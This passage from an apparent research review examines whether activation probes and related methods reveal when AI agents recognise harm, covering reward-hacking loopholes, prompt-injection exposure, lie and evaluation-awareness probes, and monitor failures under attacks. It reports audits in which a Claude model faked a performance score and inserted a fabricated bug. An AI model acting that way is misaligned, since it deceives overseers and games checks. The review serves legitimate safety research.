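Luo and colleagues also applied the probe to the step just before each harmful command. It flagged 12 of 13 such steps for LLaMA and 30 of 31 for Qwen, which they treat as preliminary evidence that harm can be predicted from the activations before it occurs. Neither set contains any harmless trajectories, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The earlier step might, for example, create an empty script that a later step fills with malicious code. The study's labelling rules count that earlier step as harmless,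 yet the probe flags nearly all of these steps. It is probably responding to something both steps share, most likely the malicious request.

A test with prompt injection supports the same interpretation. The user's task was harmless, but a tool's output contained a malicious instruction. Luo and colleagues chose runs in which the Qwen agent had followed that instruction, and the probe did not reliably detect the danger. We would expect this result if the probe had learned to recognise malicious requests from users. Qwen could still have represented the danger along a different direction.

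Probes score lower when no malicious request reveals the answer. Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, benign examples, or a mixture, and placed them in a text-based household game with added loopholes. For instance, an agent could pick an easy grader or claim to have finished when it had not. The game recorded whether the agent used a loophole, so the labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the transcript.

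The activation score comes from a classifier that distinguishes the activations of hack-trained models from those of benign ones. Scores from the agent's reasoning at one step predicted a loophole action at the next step with an AUROC of 0.77. Flagging the highest-scoring fifth of steps caught 68% of the 184 loophole actions. For bad actions more broadly, including invalid moves, the AUROC was only 0.57. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted these slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.60.

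A high activation score also didn't mean that the agent would exploit a loophole. The Qwen model trained only on hacking examples had the highest average score, but a model trained on a mixture used loopholes much more often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score describes a latent tendency that leads to risky actions only in some contexts. These results could occur even if the agent didn't represent its action as wrong. The classifier learned to distinguish which training a model had received, and a model could have been trained to pick easy graders without representing this as cheating.

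### How close the evidence comes to the agent's own representation of risk

All four studies assign labels without checking what the acting model knows. An agent that doesn't know a deletion is harmful gets the same "harmful" label as one that knows but decides other considerations outweigh the harm, so a probe that fits the labels well has to give both a high score. A better design would take its labels from the model's own judgments and then look for the same signal when the model acts, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues do.

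Another useful test is to change the harm while keeping everything else the same. *Agent Safety From Within* has the best experiment of this kind, separate from its six-benchmark probe. It uses 180 pairs of TraceSafe trajectories in which every message and the final action are identical, and only the description of the called tool differs. In one pair, the agent passes a user's credentials to a Twitter login tool. The safe version names and describes the tool's two inputs, "username" and "password". The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without describing them, so the agent could easily put the password where the public username belongs.

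The researchers computed a contrast vector from some of the pairs and tested it on the others. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the unsafe version scored higher in 98% of held-out pairs. They then made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. These trajectories scored almost the same as the unedited ones (54%), so the signal depends on a connection between the flaw and the action. The outputs of three guard models did no better than chance on the safe-unsafe pairs, but a contrast vector applied to their activations ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

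This design rules out explanations based on the user's request or the wording of the command. It leaves open whether the model represents a danger or only that the called tool is poorly described. Nobody reran the trajectories after the edit, so "unsafe" means that TraceSafe specifies a hazard, not that a password actually leaked. The probe also reads the last token of the finished trajectory, after the call. A version of this test for the disk case would assign the six owners either to the folder the agent is about to delete or to one it leaves alone, and read the agent's own activations at the decision position. A difference between the two would show that the agent had connected the owners with its target, though perhaps not that it regarded the deletion as harmful to them.

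In the same paper, contrast vectors for unsafe tool use and for openly harmful content point in nearly unrelated directions. To check that this was not a side effect of using two datasets, the researchers took both kinds of harm from a single benchmark and removed the direction that separates unsafe from safe trajectories in general. Probes then had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind they were trained on and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. A probe trained on malicious requests may therefore give a low score even when an agent recognizes that it is about to make a careless mistake.

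In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) probe more directly for what a model is thinking. They break misalignment down into 18 indicators, each a specific cognitive process, and train linear probes to detect these in the activations, using multi-turn conversations generated by an automated pipeline. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes reach an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks that differ from the training data, with few false alarms on ordinary conversations.

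In principle, probes for separate thought processes suit questions about knowledge better than a single "harmful" score does. But the 0.935 figure measures how well the probes detect misaligned behaviour and does not independently confirm that the named process took place inside the model. The probes also only match a strong AI judge, so the result does not show that the activations contain more than a careful reader could find in the text. The behaviours that motivate the work include strategic deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but an agent that deletes a folder because it never thought about the owners is doing neither.

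Most evidence that activations contain more than the text conveys comes from research outside agents. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* uses a model's reasoning to predict whether its final response will be safe. A linear probe on the activations significantly outperformed humans, highly capable language models and text classifiers that all worked from the written reasoning, which makes it less likely that the probe was just picking up obvious wording. But it could still have been detecting whether the model would comply, as could Luo and colleagues' probe.

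Beating an AI judge, as Luo and colleagues do, appears to be a fairly weak test. A forum post, *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, compares ways of predicting facts about a model from its written reasoning, including whether a Gemma model will delete itself. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored well above chance on data unlike its training data, and on average the methods that used no language model beat the language-model monitors. The ranking is tentative because there were only seven tasks. A word-frequency classifier trained on Luo and colleagues' labels and given the same context would be harder to beat.

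*Goal-Drift Probes* runs more thorough checks, although it predicts task failure rather than harm. It probes the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent in the same household game, without the loopholes, and predicts three steps ahead that a run will fail, with an AUROC of 0.989. The paper compares this result with a baseline built from the agent's behaviour, with random projections of the activations, and with shuffled labels. It also removes all linear information about the step number, which could reveal the outcome if failing runs tend to last longer. The AUROC stays at 0.939 or above at every layer. The equivalent check for a harm probe would be to remove all information about the user's request from the activations and test whether the probe still identifies which commands will do damage.

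## When a probe reports knowledge the model may not have

A probe can match its labels perfectly and still mislead researchers about what the model knows. When an agent is about to delete /data/shared, the probe may pick up something other than a representation of harm, such as the coming command, the topic of the task, or alarming words in the file listing. Any of these can produce a high score even if the agent has not worked out that the deletion will hurt anyone. Researchers can test for each of them, but they need more than one control to cover them all.

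### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself trained, so with enough parameters and examples it can memorise which inputs go with which labels. We can then learn little about the model from the probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags based on a language model's activation for that word.

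Their control task uses the same sentences and the same set of tags, but gives each distinct word a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag of each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

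| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags, but it also gets most of the random tags right, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word the probe is looking at.

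An equivalent test for agents would randomly label each command name "harmful" or "harmless". Suppose a probe reaches 95% accuracy when trained on the real labels and 93% when trained on the random ones. The probe can evidently identify the coming command by name and recall a memorised label. It may still have detected harm when trained on the real labels, but the 95% accuracy doesn't show that it did. Testing the probe on commands absent from its training data also helps, because memorised labels can't help it there.

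Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Applying them to harm is harder still, because the same command can be harmful in one folder and harmless in another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it one fixed tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise the tags.

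Selectivity can also rank methods misleadingly. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags.

An alternative measure is description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple rule need far fewer bits than an arbitrary list. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites an example from Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on a control task with random labels. Despite the similar accuracies, the real labels took 85 kilobits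 to communicate and the random ones took 470.

### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

A probe that has not memorised anything may still have learned to detect dangerous vocabulary. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to operate websites, using only harmless demonstrations, in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. The agents became more capable but also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. To test whether the agents still represented the harm, the researchers trained linear probes to separate 920 harmful instructions from 920 ordinary ones, then applied the probes to each token of 70 harmful web tasks.

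The table gives the probes' scores before the sigmoid, so a positive score means "harmful". The last two columns concern a safety prefix, a sentence the researchers placed at the start of the agent's response to make it refuse harmful tasks.

| Agent | Average over the input | Last token | Last token with safety prefix | How the prefix ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | −4.87 | 2.29 | "harmful or unethical" |
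| GLM-4-9B | 3.93 | −6.88 | 0.11 | "explain your refusal" |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.45 | −8.18 | 3.91 | "damage or misconduct" |

Llama's average score over the input corresponds to a probability of harm above 99%, but its score at the last token, just before the agent responds, corresponds to less than 1%. The probes gave high scores to openly harmful tokens such as "hacking tools", and Hahm and colleagues conclude that safety-relevant information persists in the agents. That may be true, but a probe that had only learned to recognize alarming words would produce the same high averages, so the scores are not evidence that the agent had connected those words with what it was about to do.

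Wording might explain part of the prefix's effect. When the prefix is added, the last token the probe reads belongs to the prefix, and the scores are highest for the two agents whose prefixes end with words for wrongdoing. Three agents are too few to be confident about this, and the prefixes did make the agents refuse more often.

Phrasing can mislead a probe as well. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases came close, with most of its scores above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites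 as malicious.

When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites, the Llama and Qwen probes classified at least 96% of them correctly. Phrasing had been a reliable cue in training because the malicious and ordinary requests came from different datasets, written in different styles. The probes were also sensitive to vocabulary. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a Python process, they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions.

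*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, concludes that probes for harmful requests respond partly to something beyond the words. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed a baseline that used only the words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

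The basic control is to train a classifier on the text with the same labels and measure how much the probe improves on it. Researchers can also remove examples that are too easy. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a word-counting classifier to find and delete training examples whose labels could be predicted from single words such as "minor" or "trivial".

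### The situation instead of the action

After removing telltale words, a probe can still detect a task's topic. Suppose agents do harm in 80 of 100 server-maintenance tasks and in 20 of 100 email tasks. A probe that detects only whether a task is server maintenance has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 tasks. Computing the AUROC separately for each kind of task exposes the problem, because the probe then does no better than chance.

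Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) found that their probes decoded a prompt's domain with 99.9% accuracy but the model's future behaviour with only 80.1%. The behaviour figure is 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common behaviour would score, which implies a baseline of about 75%.

The domain alone could account for a gain of this size. For example, there might be ten equally common domains, with the usual behaviour much more common in nine of them but occurring only 25% of the time in the tenth. A probe that detects the tenth domain can predict the other behaviour there and be right 75% of the time instead of 25%. This raises its accuracy over all ten domains by 5 points without any information about what the model will do in a particular case.

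Fomin, David and LeVi also examined a minimal pair, two inputs that are the same up to some point and then differ. The model's states were indistinguishable before the first difference. This follows because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but it is a useful check.

In the disk case, the agent first sees the owners' names in the output of the second tool call. If one version of the task has six owners and another has only the user, the agent's activations are the same in both until that output arrives. A high probe score before then can reflect at most a guess based on the situation, not knowledge of who owns the folder. Researchers need to know that earlier score before they interpret the score at the deletion. In the neural-implant case in *Agent Safety From Within*, for example, most of the probe's high score was already present when the patient made the request.

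Prompt injection raises the same difficulty. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect whether an agent's input contains an injected instruction. These probes also work on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The paper interprets this to mean that assistant training does not fully connect the model's knowledge to safe action.

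The label "exposed to an injection" applies both to agents that follow the planted instruction and to agents that ignore it, so a probe can fit the label without any information about what the agent chose to do. A base model might also represent that a passage looks like a command from an outsider without representing that obeying it would cause harm.

Better evidence comes from *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), whose labels describe how models responded to potentially malicious prompts. Probes that took the maximum over the reasoning tokens predicted harmful responses with an average AUROC of 0.925. Probes on the last token alone averaged 0.720 and did worse in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The paper argues that the probes extract harmfulness rather than formatting, because they did not need training examples in exactly the model's own format.

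That argument doesn't rule out the situation as an explanation, because a harmful response is more likely after a harmful prompt. Taking the maximum also lets one alarming token in the reasoning determine the score. Researchers could separate these explanations by sampling many responses to the same prompt and testing whether the probe picks out the harmful ones.

Some probes are designed to detect the situation. McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction as one whose text indicates that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes whether the model answers it carefully or recklessly. Such a probe can help identify conversations that deserve a closer look, but a high score isn't evidence that the model expects its own action to cause harm.

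### Contrasts that differ in more than harm

Contrast vectors are also vulnerable to unintended differences between the prompts. Fomin, David and LeVi built a direction that perfectly separated the two sides of the contrast it was built from (AUROC 1.000). But in the cases where it was supposed to be informative, its score never crossed the threshold (0 of 143 and 0 of 342). True crossing rates above roughly 2% and 1%, respectively, are therefore unlikely.

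A badly placed threshold could also produce these zeros, so the counts aren't enough to determine what the direction had captured. They do show that a direction may not work elsewhere even if it perfectly separates the construction prompts.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording of a contrast matters. The study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it, but researchers build refusal and truthfulness directions the same way. Noël wrote six phrasings that present a prompt as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired them to make 36 contrasts around identical task texts.

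Two directions built from the same contrast but different halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Directions from different contrasts had a similarity of 0.37. The wording also changed the trend with model size. Across four Qwen models, the signal got stronger with size under one description of ordinary use (a correlation of +0.94) and weaker under another (−0.82).

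For contrast vectors, Noël adapts Hewitt and Liang's control by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This removes the contrast's meaning but keeps the same prompts, averaging and choice of the best layer. If every pair differs in the same way, the flipped differences mostly cancel out.

On a published measure of evaluation awareness, these meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% of the reported values. This is partly because the measure takes the best score over all layers, which gives even an arbitrary direction many chances to score well, and partly because the test data are easy to separate by wording. A word-counting classifier told the two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.993, and it did equally well on a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions. Noël's claim is about the measurement, not about whether models represent being evaluated.

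A probe's training examples often differ in their instructions as well as in the property the probe is meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a deception probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions learns to detect whether the instruction was deceptive. A harm probe has the same weakness if all its harmful examples begin by telling the agent to cause damage. It may then give a high score to an agent that receives a malicious instruction and ignores it.

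Researchers can detect this by testing the probe on data where the suspected cue and the property of interest conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One lie probe had an AUROC of 0.899 on answers the model gave while playing various personas, but only 0.105 on data where truth conflicted with compliance with instructions. That is far below chance, so the probe usually ranked truths and lies in the wrong order, as we would expect if it had been tracking compliance. Its AUROC was still 1.000 on data where the true answer was the less likely one, so likelihood is a poor explanation of its scores.

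### Misnamed features and text about harm

Features from sparse autoencoders don't require a contrast, but their labels usually reflect only the strongest activations, and weaker ones can have other causes. Suppose a feature labelled "destroying other people's data" is active at 60 agent steps. At 15 of them the agent destroys someone else's data, and at the other 45 it deletes its own temporary files. The feature responds to deletion in general, so when it is active, there is only a 25% chance that the agent is doing what the label describes.

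A label can also be too broad. A feature named "harm" might respond to cyberattacks but not to careless deletions, so its inactivity during a deletion would be very little evidence about whether the model recognized the harm. Researchers can check a label by sampling steps at all levels of activation and having people judge whether each step fits the label without seeing its activation level. They also need to look for steps that fit the label but leave the feature inactive.

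The direction a probe finds can be misnamed in the same way. Hahm and colleagues trained their probes to separate harmful instructions from benign ones. When they steered the Llama agent by adding its probe's direction to its activations, its refusals rose from 6% to 96% on harmful tasks, but also from 0% to 98% on harmless ones. "Refusal" would be at least as good a name for this direction as "harm". Steering the Qwen agent raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 12% to 45% and left its refusals of harmless tasks at 0%, which fits the label "harm" better.

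Even an accurately labelled feature can be active because the model is reading or writing about harm, as in the transcripts that Anthropic had to discard. An agent might summarise a report on an accidental deletion, or write a warning never to delete a shared folder. Both texts are about destroying colleagues' work, but the agent isn't about to destroy anything. Useful controls include incident reports, quotations, security training material and warnings.

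*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests probes on requests of this kind. The study contains 450 pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, where one asks for help with something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysis or moderation. Schwarz trained simple probes for five models on standard harmful and harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the pairs. On a main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 to 0.701–0.860.

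The probes still scored the harmful request above its partner in about 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well for all of them. The original thresholds flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same probes rarely flagged XSTest's harmless questions, on which Wang and colleagues' probes did badly, so a probe can pass a test for alarming words and still flag many legitimate requests.

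New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations contained the relevant information, but the probes trained on standard requests had learned an easier distinction.

### The same words with one fact changed

A matched design for the disk case would change only who owns the files, which would belong to six colleagues in one version and to the user in the other. The user's request, the agent's tools, and the format and length of the listing would stay the same. Researchers would read the agent's activations at the decision position and keep the pairs in which it then writes the same deletion command. A probe that responds only to the topic, the request or the command would score both versions equally.

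*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. The paper tests whether a model's activations contain information about where an unchosen path would have led. In one experiment, a probe could get the answer by elimination, because identifying the chosen path was enough to identify the unchosen target. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds with the same chosen path and the same two alternatives, B and C. B continues in one world, and C continues in the other. A decoder that uses only information common to both worlds must give the same answer in both, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

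In the repaired experiment, decoding accuracy was 52.1%, which was not significantly above chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacked the information, because a failed probe may have missed it. The study's positive controls did show that the method could detect a signal when one was present.

Paired success also needs the right baseline. A probe that guesses independently in the two versions gets both right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers gets both right 50% of the time, even if it can't distinguish the harmful version from the other. Sion noticed this before collecting data for the repaired experiment and replaced paired success with accuracy for each world, which has a baseline of 50%.

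Even a perfect result on the disk pairs would leave several explanations open. The two inputs must differ somewhere, and the probe may detect that difference without any representation of harm. It could respond to the presence of several names, for example. Researchers can address this by crossing the ownership of the folder with a second fact:

| Owner of the files | Second fact | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
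| Six colleagues | They have no other copy | Harmful |
| Six colleagues | They have copied their files and approved the deletion | Harmless |
| The user | Nothing else depends on the folder | Harmless |
| The user | Another team's service reads from the folder | Harmful |

With equal numbers of each version, a probe that detects only the six names or only the user's ownership has an AUROC of 0.5. To do well, a probe needs information about how the two facts combine. A stronger test is to train the probe on these facts and evaluate it on others, such as a legal requirement to keep the files. Success would suggest that the probe detects something common to different kinds of damage. This could still be a general signal that something is unusual, so the test set also needs surprising facts that make no deletion harmful.

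If the agent deletes the user's folder but leaves the colleagues' folder alone, the probe may be detecting the coming refusal rather than knowledge of the harm. Keeping only pairs in which the agent deletes both folders prevents this, but favours cases in which the agent overlooked who owned the folders. A low score in those cases might mean that the agent never worked out the harm, or that the probe missed it. A high score would be much better evidence that the agent had represented the harm, although the representation might not have influenced the command.

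## Telling retrieved from unretrieved knowledge at the moment of choice

Suppose the agent deletes the colleagues' folder and a harm probe gives a low score at the decision position. To call the agent's knowledge unretrieved, researchers have to show that the model had the knowledge and that it was not active when the model selected the deletion. They can show that the model had the knowledge by questioning it directly. A single low score is weak evidence that the knowledge was inactive, because the researchers may have looked at the wrong moment or used a probe that misses this kind of harm.

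### When the choice is made

The model may settle on an action before the decision position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a clear case in a Claude model. The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. The prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch before answering with one letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the representations of these words between the two prompts reversed the answers, which shows that the plan that determined the answer existed before the model wrote anything.

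Similarly, an agent might decide on the deletion when it reads that the disk is full. A harm representation that first appears at the decision position could still make the agent change its plan, but it played no part in forming that plan.

A model may also represent the harm only after it has started acting. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model was typing the false values. By then part of the edit was in the input, so this reading can't establish that the model represented the manipulation when it chose to edit. In another audit, the model failed to find a bug and decided to insert a fabricated one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting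 deception. Because of that timing, these readings are better evidence of awareness at the moment of choice. The timing of the readings also needs checking in the leaked-answer episode in Anthropic's models, which a later section covers.

Timing also matters within a single token, because the layers run in sequence. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Similarly, a harm representation that forms at the decision position, but only after the layers that select the command, would form too late to influence that choice.

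Conversely, finding no sign of knowledge at the decision position can mislead, because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues added the lens direction for "lightning" to the activations on a user's message that asked the model to report any implanted thought. The model reported lightning at the appropriate point in its reply and not before. Similarly, an agent's recognition that the files belong to colleagues could be represented at the tokens of the folder listing, where the agent could draw on it when choosing but a probe that reads only the last token would miss it.

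| Where researchers read | What a high harm score may reflect | What a low harm score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The request, before the listing | The type of task | The agent has not yet seen the owners |
| The owners' names in the listing | The names themselves, or recognition of a risk | The agent draws the inference later |
| The written reasoning | A sentence the agent has just written | The harm is not worked out yet |
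| The decision position | Harm that is active as the action begins | No retrieval, or a representation held at earlier tokens |
| After the command and its result | Damage noticed afterwards | A probe that cannot detect this harm |

The last row helps check the probe itself. Once a tool's output reports that six people have lost their files, the harm should be much easier to represent. If the probe still doesn't fire, its failure to fire earlier is very weak evidence that the agent hadn't recognised the harm. If it fires after the report but not before the command, the agent may have recognised the harm late, although the wording of the report could also have triggered the probe.

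Researchers can also follow a probe's score token by token. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* does this and finds that the score's trend and volatility help predict a model's later behaviour, and that the full trajectory is more informative than any single reading. In the disk case, if the score peaked halfway through the reasoning and then stayed low, the agent probably did think of the harm, but may have dismissed the risk or lost track of it.

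### What a silent probe is worth

How much a low score should change our minds depends on two error rates. Let d be the detection rate, the share of cases with a retrieved harm in which the probe responds. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of cases without a retrieved harm in which it responds anyway. If p is the probability of retrieval before the reading, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a silent one:

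P(retrieved | silent) = (1 − d)p / [(1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

Suppose an agent makes 200 deletions and retrieves its knowledge of the harm in 100 of them. A probe with a detection rate of d = 0.8 and a false alarm rate of f = 0.1 does not fire in 20 of the cases with retrieval and 90 of those without. When the probe does not fire, the probability that the agent retrieved the knowledge therefore falls from 50% to 20/110, or about 18%. If the detection rate drops to 0.4 in agent settings and the false alarm rate stays the same, the probe does not fire in 60 cases with retrieval and 90 without, and the probability falls only to 60/150, or 40%.

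The starting probability also matters. If we have reason to think that the agent retrieves such harms 80% of the time, a negative result from the better probe leaves the probability at 47%, and one from the weaker probe leaves it at 73%. A second negative result helps only if the second probe can catch cases that the first one misses. Negative results from two independent probes with d = 0.8 would lower an even prior to about 5%.

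Researchers cannot measure d directly because they have no labels showing when an agent has retrieved a harm. Published studies usually calculate detection rates over all harmful steps, including those where the agent did not retrieve the harm. Suppose an agent retrieved the harm at only 50 of 100 harmful steps, and the probe above responds at 40 of those 50 and at 5 of the other 50. A study would report a detection rate of 45%, although the rate for retrieved harm is 80%. The reported rate can also be too high if the probe responds to the coming command instead of the harm.

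### Why detection falls

The simplest reason is that the probe reads the wrong layer. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 18 models to detect incorrect tool calls, such as calls with a wrong value or an invented parameter. They sampled every fifth layer and found that probes generally worked best in the middle to late layers, often not in the final one. Most of the models they analysed had an AUROC above 0.80 across most layers. The probes read the last token of the finished call, which is suitable for catching an error before the software runs the call but can't show what the model represented before writing it.

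A feature dictionary or word list may also have no entry for the relevant concept. The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and no single word means "files that someone else still needs".

A shift in the appropriate threshold is harder to notice, because AUROC can stay the same. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for cases with and without retrieval. A detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 then imply an AUROC of about 0.93. If every score is 1.1 standard deviations lower in agent transcripts than in the training data, the AUROC stays at 0.93, but detection at the old threshold falls to 0.4. False alarms also fall, to about 0.01. If retrieval was 50% likely beforehand, it is still 38% likely when the probe does not detect it. Researchers can fix this by choosing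 a new threshold on agent transcripts, if they have some with trustworthy labels.

A probe may also have learned a different kind of harm. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for household robots. Some were openly dangerous, such as "ignite the curtain", while others used ordinary words but were physically dangerous, such as "microwave an egg". They trained one probe for each kind, to separate it from safe instructions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two probes' directions were 76 degrees apart.

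Probes trained on different examples of the same thing also differ, so that angle needs a baseline. The researchers split the 300 unsafe instructions at random into groups of the same two sizes and repeated the procedure. The average angle was 60 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and no random split reached 76. The two kinds of danger therefore differ in the activations, but they are related, since the angle between their simple contrast vectors was only 49 degrees. Larger Qwen models had similar angles between their probes, but the researchers ran the random-split test only on the smallest.

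Confusing the two can matter a lot in practice. An earlier method, which compares activations with prototypes of harmful content, detected only 10% to 19% of the physical dangers. With a detection rate of 0.15 and our false alarm rate of 0.1, a negative result would lower a 50% prior only to 49%.

Wang and colleagues then trained a single probe, PRISM, on both kinds of danger. It was 86% to 88% accurate on the household tasks, but a word-frequency classifier reached 80%. For a stricter test, they built 10,000 instructions in which the danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, much like the crossed design for the disk case. Neither the object nor the place alone predicts the label, and the word-frequency classifier scored an AUROC of 0.497, which is about chance. PRISM reached 0.718 on combinations absent from its training data, compared with 0.398 for a control whose labels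 had nothing to do with physics. The activations therefore contain some information about how the object and the place combine.

On a sample of 2,000 of these instructions, PRISM's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe instructions) was 0.671. If its error rates were equal on both, an instruction with a 50% prior probability of being dangerous would still have a 33% probability after PRISM failed to flag it. Even these figures may not carry over to agents, because PRISM reads the end of an instruction, before any agent has gathered information or chosen an action.

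In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether a probe still works when conditions change. They trained probes on last-layer hidden states from ordinary agent runs, taken just before each tool call, to predict whether the call would match the benchmark's correct one. They then tested the probes on new tasks, including runs under three kinds of attack.

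| Condition | Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | Uncertainty of the call's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 |

The values are AUROCs. The probe held up under two attacks but fell below chance under the third, system override. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the tokens in its call barely changed. On the two smaller models, system override lowered the probes' AUROCs much less, from 0.621 to 0.575 and from 0.699 to 0.621.

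The cause of the drop is unknown. The uncertainty measure could still distinguish incorrect calls from correct ones, but it uses the call itself, and that information might not have been available at the earlier position where the probe read. The labels also mark whether a call was correct, not whether it was harmful. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a detection rate from ordinary runs will hold under attack, or that a probe that works under one attack will work under another.

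### Whether decodable information counts as retrieved

A probe's response can also be misleading. In the strict test with objects and places, PRISM did better than Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters that were judging whether each instruction was dangerous. The Qwen models' balanced accuracy was between 0.538 and 0.577. This may mean that activations contain information about danger that the models can't use when they answer. But only PRISM had labelled examples to learn from, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

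The Jacobian lens offers a stricter way to define retrieval, because it looks for information in a form that the rest of the model can use. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues consider a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t, and compute its effect on the final-layer activations at that token and every later one. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

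Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its typical contribution to the final layer, and the model's own output matrix W_U converts the result into a score for each word:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts picks out what an activation disposes the model to say in general, rather than what it causes in one context. The researchers use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can reconstruct. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

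Multi-step reasoning seems to depend heavily on this small component. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent "spider" internally without writing the word. Swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

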